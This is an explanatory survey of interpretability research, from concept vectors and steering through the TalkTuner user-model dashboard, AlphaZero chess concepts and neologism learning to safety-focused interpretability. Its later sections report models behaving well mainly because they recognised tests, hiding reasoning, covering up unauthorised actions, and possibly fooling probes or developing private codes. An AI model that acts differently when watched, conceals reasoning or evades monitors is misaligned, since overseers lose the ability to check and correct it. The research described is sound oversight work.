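A CAV, a truthfulness direction and a steering vector are all directions that researchers derive from contrasting examples, and they differ mainly in use. If an activation is a = (1, 2) and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) from the zebra example, a researcher reads the concept by computing a · v = 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. To steer, the researcher replaces a with a + αv. With α = 5, the activation becomes (4, 6) and the reading rises to 7.2.

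TCAV does neither and uses only S, the slope of the class score along v. A very small push changes the score by about α × S, but the network may respond quite differently to a large one, so the researcher has to run it to find out. The Othello study describes its latent saliency maps as a generalisation of TCAV because they use the full push instead of the slope.

In 2019, SMILY's sliders already added CAVs to a search query. In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) cite that work alongside later research on steering language models. Steering has other precursors, and *Inference-Time Intervention* credits earlier work that used steering vectors to change a text's style.

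All these methods work best if each concept has its own direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. A network can fit three by spacing them 120 degrees apart, but then a feature with strength 1 also produces a reading of −0.5 on each of the other two. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together, but it means that steering the network along one direction also changes the readings on the others.

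Wattenberg carried out the paper's first investigations of how correlated features are arranged. He also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. Earlier, he, Nanda and Lee had found that attention heads in Othello-GPT's first layer compute which squares are empty. This work is clearly mechanistic interpretability. Kim distinguishes between studying a network as an object of science and learning enough to use it safely. This distinction describes different projects well, but it doesn't divide researchers into two groups.

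### The case for a dashboard

In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed a live display beside the chatbot conversation, which would make such readings available to people who will never train a probe. They pointed out that cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers, while a chatbot offers only its text. The display would show the user model, the language model's internal representation of the person it is talking to, and the system model, its representation of itself. The system model might include whether the language model is producing fiction or fact, or features related to deception.

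Viégas had noticed the user model while using ChatGPT in Portuguese, her native language. She asked what to wear to a formal work event, and ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to feminine forms when she suggested a dress (Weaver, 2025, *Inside the Black Box*). In English, the same assumption could have shaped the advice without showing in the grammar.

The proposal assumes that networks contain interpretable models of their world, which Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledged was controversial. They had run no user studies and had found no user model in any large system. They argued that a few readable features could still be useful even if much of the network remained obscure. They answered the objection that a chatbot can already express anything in words by pointing out that people also rely on faces and gestures when they talk. A better reply is that language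 models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer, so asking a chatbot about its assumptions isn't a reliable substitute for measuring them.

They also doubted that a display should show everything it could. For example, a programming assistant might accurately estimate a developer's skill, but some developers would find the estimate insulting.

### TalkTuner

Chen, Wu and colleagues built and tested such a display, TalkTuner, at the Harvard lab and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). It shows what a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 represents about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The team had no real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play users of each kind. They dropped a non-binary category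 because the generated conversations mixed up gender identity and sexual orientation.

TalkTuner uses separate probes for reading and for control. To read gender, the program adds the words "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's message and applies a probe to the activation at the end of those words. These reading probes were right on 94% to 98% of the synthetic conversations held back for testing. The control probes, which use the activation at the end of the user's message, were slightly less accurate at reading but better for steering.

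To test the steering, the team wrote 30 questions for each attribute and had the model answer each one under opposite settings, such as male and female. GPT-4 then matched the answers to the settings, correctly for 93% to 100% of questions with the control probes and 80% to 93% with the reading probes. Some effects were troubling. The model normally listed both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but with the user's status set to low, it answered that no direct flights existed.

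Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, then asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each did one task with a plain chatbot, one with the display added and one with the display and its controls. After six turns of conversation, the display was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

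People liked the dashboard and, when asked whether they wanted to see the user model, gave an average of 6.1 out of 7. However, five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy. Nearly half used the controls to uncover biased answers. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, lowered his status on the dashboard, and got an itinerary of only eight days. The researchers hadn't anticipated that bias, and his discovery of it is the study's best evidence that lay users can find things experts miss.

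### Can the display mislead?

A wrong entry on the dashboard can mean that the chatbot has misjudged the user or that the probe has misread the chatbot, and the two errors call for opposite reactions. One man saw that TalkTuner had classified him as a woman, and the chatbot was indeed suggesting dresses. The display had correctly shown the chatbot's mistake, as it is meant to. Chen and colleagues saw this several times, but the 78% figure can't separate the two kinds of error because it compares the display only with the user.

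The number on the screen can be misread. The reading probe works on a sentence about the user's gender that the program has inserted, so it may pick up what the model can infer when prompted, whether or not that inference affects the answer. The steering tests show that the model's answers respond to these attributes, but not that the number on the screen shaped a particular reply.

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had judged them correctly. But a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give bad travel advice, so this is a poor reason to trust its answers. Other participants lost trust for a good reason. For example, one woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the better settings "didn't actually match my profile". The study didn't measure whether participants became better at telling good answers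 from bad.

A larger experiment at MIT showed a similar gap. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. The researchers had used differences between average activations to compute directions for traits such as empathy and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Before chatting, some participants saw a circular chart of how strongly their instructions activated each trait, while a control group saw only the traits' definitions. The chart raised trust in the chatbot but didn't change how people revised their instructions. SMILY had also raised trust without a measured gain in the doctors' accuracy.

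Whether the extra trust was deserved depends partly on the accuracy of the trait scores, which the team checked against instructions written to express each trait at five levels. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for traits including empathy and toxicity, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The finding that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits also relies on these scores being correct, because the team compared participants' predictions with the scores and not with what the chatbots went on to write.

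Pataranutaporn, who compares the chart to a brain scan, described the work in MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026) when the team presented it at a conference in July. Karny and colleagues cite as related work an earlier interface for viewing and changing a model's representation of its user, but they don't present their own as its successor.

Viégas and Wattenberg brought TalkTuner into policy discussions, showing it at a Berkman Klein workshop in 2025. According to Weaver, participants worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. That is a fair concern about probes trained on conversations in which one language model role-played a woman, for example. The workshop's proposals included testing on real conversations and giving people access to the traits that chatbots infer about them. Weaver also lists race among the dashboard's attributes, but the 2024 study did not cover race.

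Companies can use a chatbot's model of its user for their own purposes. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot that works out how much a buyer is ready to spend. TalkTuner was possible because Meta had released the weights of Llama 2. With a closed chatbot, only the company that runs it can read the activations, and a buyer sees the estimate only if the company chooses to show it.

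In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg also consider a model that is trying to do harm. A reading of its internal state would give people information the model may not have, but the model might learn to fool the instrument. They suggest further research and a social norm against telling a machine its own readings. The norm would offer little protection if a developer trained a model to produce reassuring readings, because training could change what the probe detects without changing the model's behaviour.

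## Kim's work on human-machine communication and the needs of AI safety, 2021 to 2026

TalkTuner and TCAV both work with concepts that people already have. Kim's essay *Beyond Interpretability* (2022) describes two overlapping spaces, H for what humans represent and M for what machines represent. Most interpretability research studies the overlap. Kim wanted to find what lies in M but outside H, and to teach it to people.

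### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In 2021 Kim and colleagues found that AlphaZero's network encodes many human chess concepts, although it was never trained on human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. Kim was the last-named author, and the journal PNAS published the work in 2025.

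Nobody can collect labelled examples of an unknown concept, so the team used AlphaZero's own choices as the contrast. Before moving, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations and settles on one line of play. If it has a reason for preferring that line, the activations along it should differ consistently from those along the lines it rejected. The method has five steps:

1. Choose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. These positions are likely to involve something the program learned late.
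2. Record one layer's activations at each step of the preferred line (z⁺) and of several rejected lines (z⁻).
3. Find the vector v with the smallest total of absolute values for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. For plans that avoid something, reverse the inequality. (A vector of zeros would meet this condition as written, so the solver also has to rule that out.)
4. Test whether v is teachable. Collect positions that exemplify it, train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to copy the final version's moves on some of them, and check whether the student improves on the rest.
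5. Test whether v is novel. Try to rebuild it from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from human games, then from the same number of its own games. Keep v only if its own games always give the closer match.

For the third step, suppose a layer has two numbers. Along the preferred line they are (1, 3) and then (2, 4), and along a rejected line they are (2, 1) and then (3, 2). The vector (0, 1) gives 3 and 4 for the preferred line, and 1 and 2 for the rejected one. Keeping the total small is meant to produce vectors like this one, which ignores the first number.

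The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the remainder, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived. As a control, the team trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these improved much less. The novelty test compares AlphaZero's activations on two collections of games, so an idea that is rare in recorded games but familiar to grandmasters could still pass.

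The human students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest players in the world. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Converted from percentages into puzzles, the results were:

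| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters improved from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 52. That is probably more than luck, although the fourth player gained only one puzzle. The cause is harder to establish. Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions, though they used such a control for the student networks. The grandmasters may therefore have picked up AlphaZero's general taste in moves rather than the particular concepts. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier.

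The players' comments help a little. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop directly to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. That pawn move allows White to give up the queen later for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before training and two of four afterwards. On another concept, a player found AlphaZero's move before training but missed it in a later puzzle. The study supports the claim that top players can quickly learn something from AlphaZero's choices, but it doesn't establish that they learned these concepts or now play better chess.

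### The case for new words

The grandmasters learned from examples because the concepts had no names. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines will need names for them. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. A direction that tracks "sentiment" in a network may only partly match the human idea, and calling it "sentiment" encourages researchers to overlook the difference. A new word reminds them that they still have to find out what it means.

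Words also settle at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair around a table would almost never be used, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys little. Hewitt and his co-authors place a complete mechanistic account of a network near the overly detailed extreme and tests of its outputs near the overly general one. They argue that a full map of the circuits wouldn't explain everything, noting that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the worm. The comparison is imperfect, since researchers can experiment far more freely on a network, which they can edit and rerun, than on a worm.

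The most damaging objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can convey any new idea. Hewitt and colleagues largely grant this, but point out that a language without the word "house" would be tiresome to use, and that nobody could form "houseboat" from a paragraph describing a house. This argument is about convenience and is weaker than the claim in their title. The Othello network's way of representing discs surprised researchers, but once they had found it, they could describe it perfectly well with "mine" and "yours".

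Their first experiments were small. In one, they trained a word to mean answers that Gemma, an open Google model, would itself rate highly. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma's answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 by its own scoring, modestly higher than the 3.2 for "extremely not". The training examples never negated the word, so Gemma was combining it with ordinary English, as their argument requires.

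### Asking a model what a word means

A language model begins by turning each word into an embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord, Kim and colleagues (2025) add a new word with its own embedding and leave the rest of the model frozen. They append a request such as "Give me a [new word] answer" to ordinary questions, and pair each question with one response that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new embedding, to make the response that shows the concept more likely. When a user leaves the word out, the model behaves exactly as before. Unlike steering, the method doesn't change the model's calculations.

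The team trained words for seven simple concepts on a small version of Gemma, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked the model, which had seen no definitions, what each word meant. For the word trained on wrong answers, the model described responses with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

A model can invent a plausible definition, so the team checked each one by putting it in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the distance covered between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples:

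(result − normal) / (training examples − normal)

For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. In an early trial Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for that new word. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average to 15.8 sentences, which is 27.1 of a possible 41.7, or 65%. The full results were:

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best single synonym |
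|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

"Lack" also cut the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model never trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they work on models but make little sense to people. Both models come from Google, so other companies' models may not respond to "lack" in the same way.

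The descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask a model what it has learned. The result also supports the objection that existing language is enough, at least for concepts this simple. But the test doesn't show that the model can inspect its own internal state, because Gemini wrote each longer description by summarising twelve answers that Gemma gave under the influence of the new word. If those answers were short, Gemini could have based its description on their length. The team suspects something similar happened with "like", where Gemini may have relied on how often the word appeared.

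Training for the "like" word started from the embedding of "single", and the model's synonyms for the trained word included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". These seem to come from the starting embedding, and none closed more than 2% of the gap. Without the plug-in test, a researcher might have mistaken them for a discovery.

The team also tried a concept closer to a machine's own, namely answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer is. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. When the goal was simply a short answer, the examples did better, at 92% against 74% for the new word. New words therefore seem most useful where people can't easily describe or demonstrate what they want.

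### Explanation as a conversation

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, extend the idea from single words to whole conversations. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, is one of the co-authors. They contrast agentic interpretability, in which a model actively helps a person understand it, with inspective interpretability, which opens up a model without its cooperation. The agentic kind has three components:

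- **Proactive assistance.** The model offers clarifications and suggests what to explore, without waiting for the right question.
- **Multi-turn interaction.** Understanding builds up over a conversation.
- **Mutual mental models.** The model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and the person forms a better picture of the model.

The paper is a proposal with no experiments. In its chess example, a talking version of AlphaZero works out that a player understands sacrifices but not slow positional play, then sets puzzles slightly above the player's level. A tutor like this could tell the four grandmasters why their own move was worse, whereas they could only study fixed lines of calculation.

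Such a method is hard to test, because the person's replies help determine the explanation. Two users will have different conversations, and the same user may have a different one the next time. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". They suggest using language models to play the human during development, then measuring what real people can do afterwards. For instance, the experimenter can count how often a person correctly predicts whether the model rates an output as a good answer to a new input. Where nobody can query the model's verdict, the experimenter can check whether the person gets better at the task, for example whether the chess player's rating rises. This is close to the application-grounded evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended in 2017.

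They also concede that a conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. Their partial answer is "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while switching off some of its connections or amplifying some of its activations, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. A model that intends to deceive would have to keep its answers consistent with whatever the intervention revealed.

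A contradiction is hard to interpret. The same paper acknowledges that models have little access to the causes of their own behaviour, so even an honest model's account could conflict with the evidence. The intervention might also damage the model's ability to answer. Before relying on surgery as a lie detector, researchers would need to test it on models they know to be honest and models they have trained to deceive.

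They would also need to know which part of the model to change, and Kim had helped show how uncertain that is. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase, Kim and two colleagues examined causal tracing, a method for finding where a language model stores a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands. A researcher adds noise to the words that name the subject so that the model no longer answers correctly, then restores the original activations in one place at a time to see which restoration recovers the answer. Other researchers had used the results to choose which layer to edit when replacing a fact. Hase and his colleagues found that tracing could identify places that mattered to the model's answer, but that the results were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where the tracing had not located the fact.

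### What safety teams want from interpretability

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reached a related conclusion about its own field in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 with Nanda among its authors. The paper reports disappointment with attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations, and later decided it would have learned more by testing them on practical tasks.

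This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, lists Kim under pragmatic interpretability. But Kim and the Google DeepMind team measure success differently. Kim wants people to understand more and values that in itself. The team considers a method successful if it helps make advanced AI safe, even if the researcher using it understands very little.

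The team's main example is a test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, derived from a single pair of prompts, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need the model's cooperation or a full account of how it worked.

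Anthropic's interpretability team has moved the same way. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) describes a shift from fully explaining networks to work that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

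In 2025 Kim and her co-authors called that moment a "crucial window" for agentic methods, because most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception. The cover-ups make that premise less reliable. Unwritten reasoning is a separate problem, since a model can leave out its reasoning without meaning to mislead anyone. The person still has less evidence for checking the model's explanation, and the model may not be able to report accurately on steps it never put into words. Cooperation is still a reasonable assumption for a chess tutor, whose advice a player can test on the board, but a poor one for an investigation into whether a model hid something.

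Some of Anthropic's recent work also uses plain language but doesn't need the model's cooperation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description is judged by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the team used the method to find cases where the model represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output, and they confirmed the findings by other means. Like plug-in evaluation, the method tests whether the words can replace the thing they describe. It has the same weakness, because nothing in the training requires the words to mean the same thing to people as to the model, and the two copies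 could develop a private code that includes words like "lack".

Kim has also worked directly on safety testing, co-writing *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023) with Toby Shevlane and researchers from several AI companies and universities. The paper argues that developers should test both whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and whether it is inclined to use them for harm. Kim's most recent confirmed affiliation is Google DeepMind, as listed on the neologism paper of October 2025. Her undated Google Research profile still lists her at Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023, so it doesn't show where she works in December 2026.

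The Sonnet 4.5 result complicates both tests of inclination and the prediction test that Kim and her colleagues proposed for agentic interpretability. The prediction test has the advantage of not depending on the model's honesty in conversation, because it compares a person's guesses with what the model does. But it assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Someone who had learned to predict Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic's original tests would have expected no misbehaviour.
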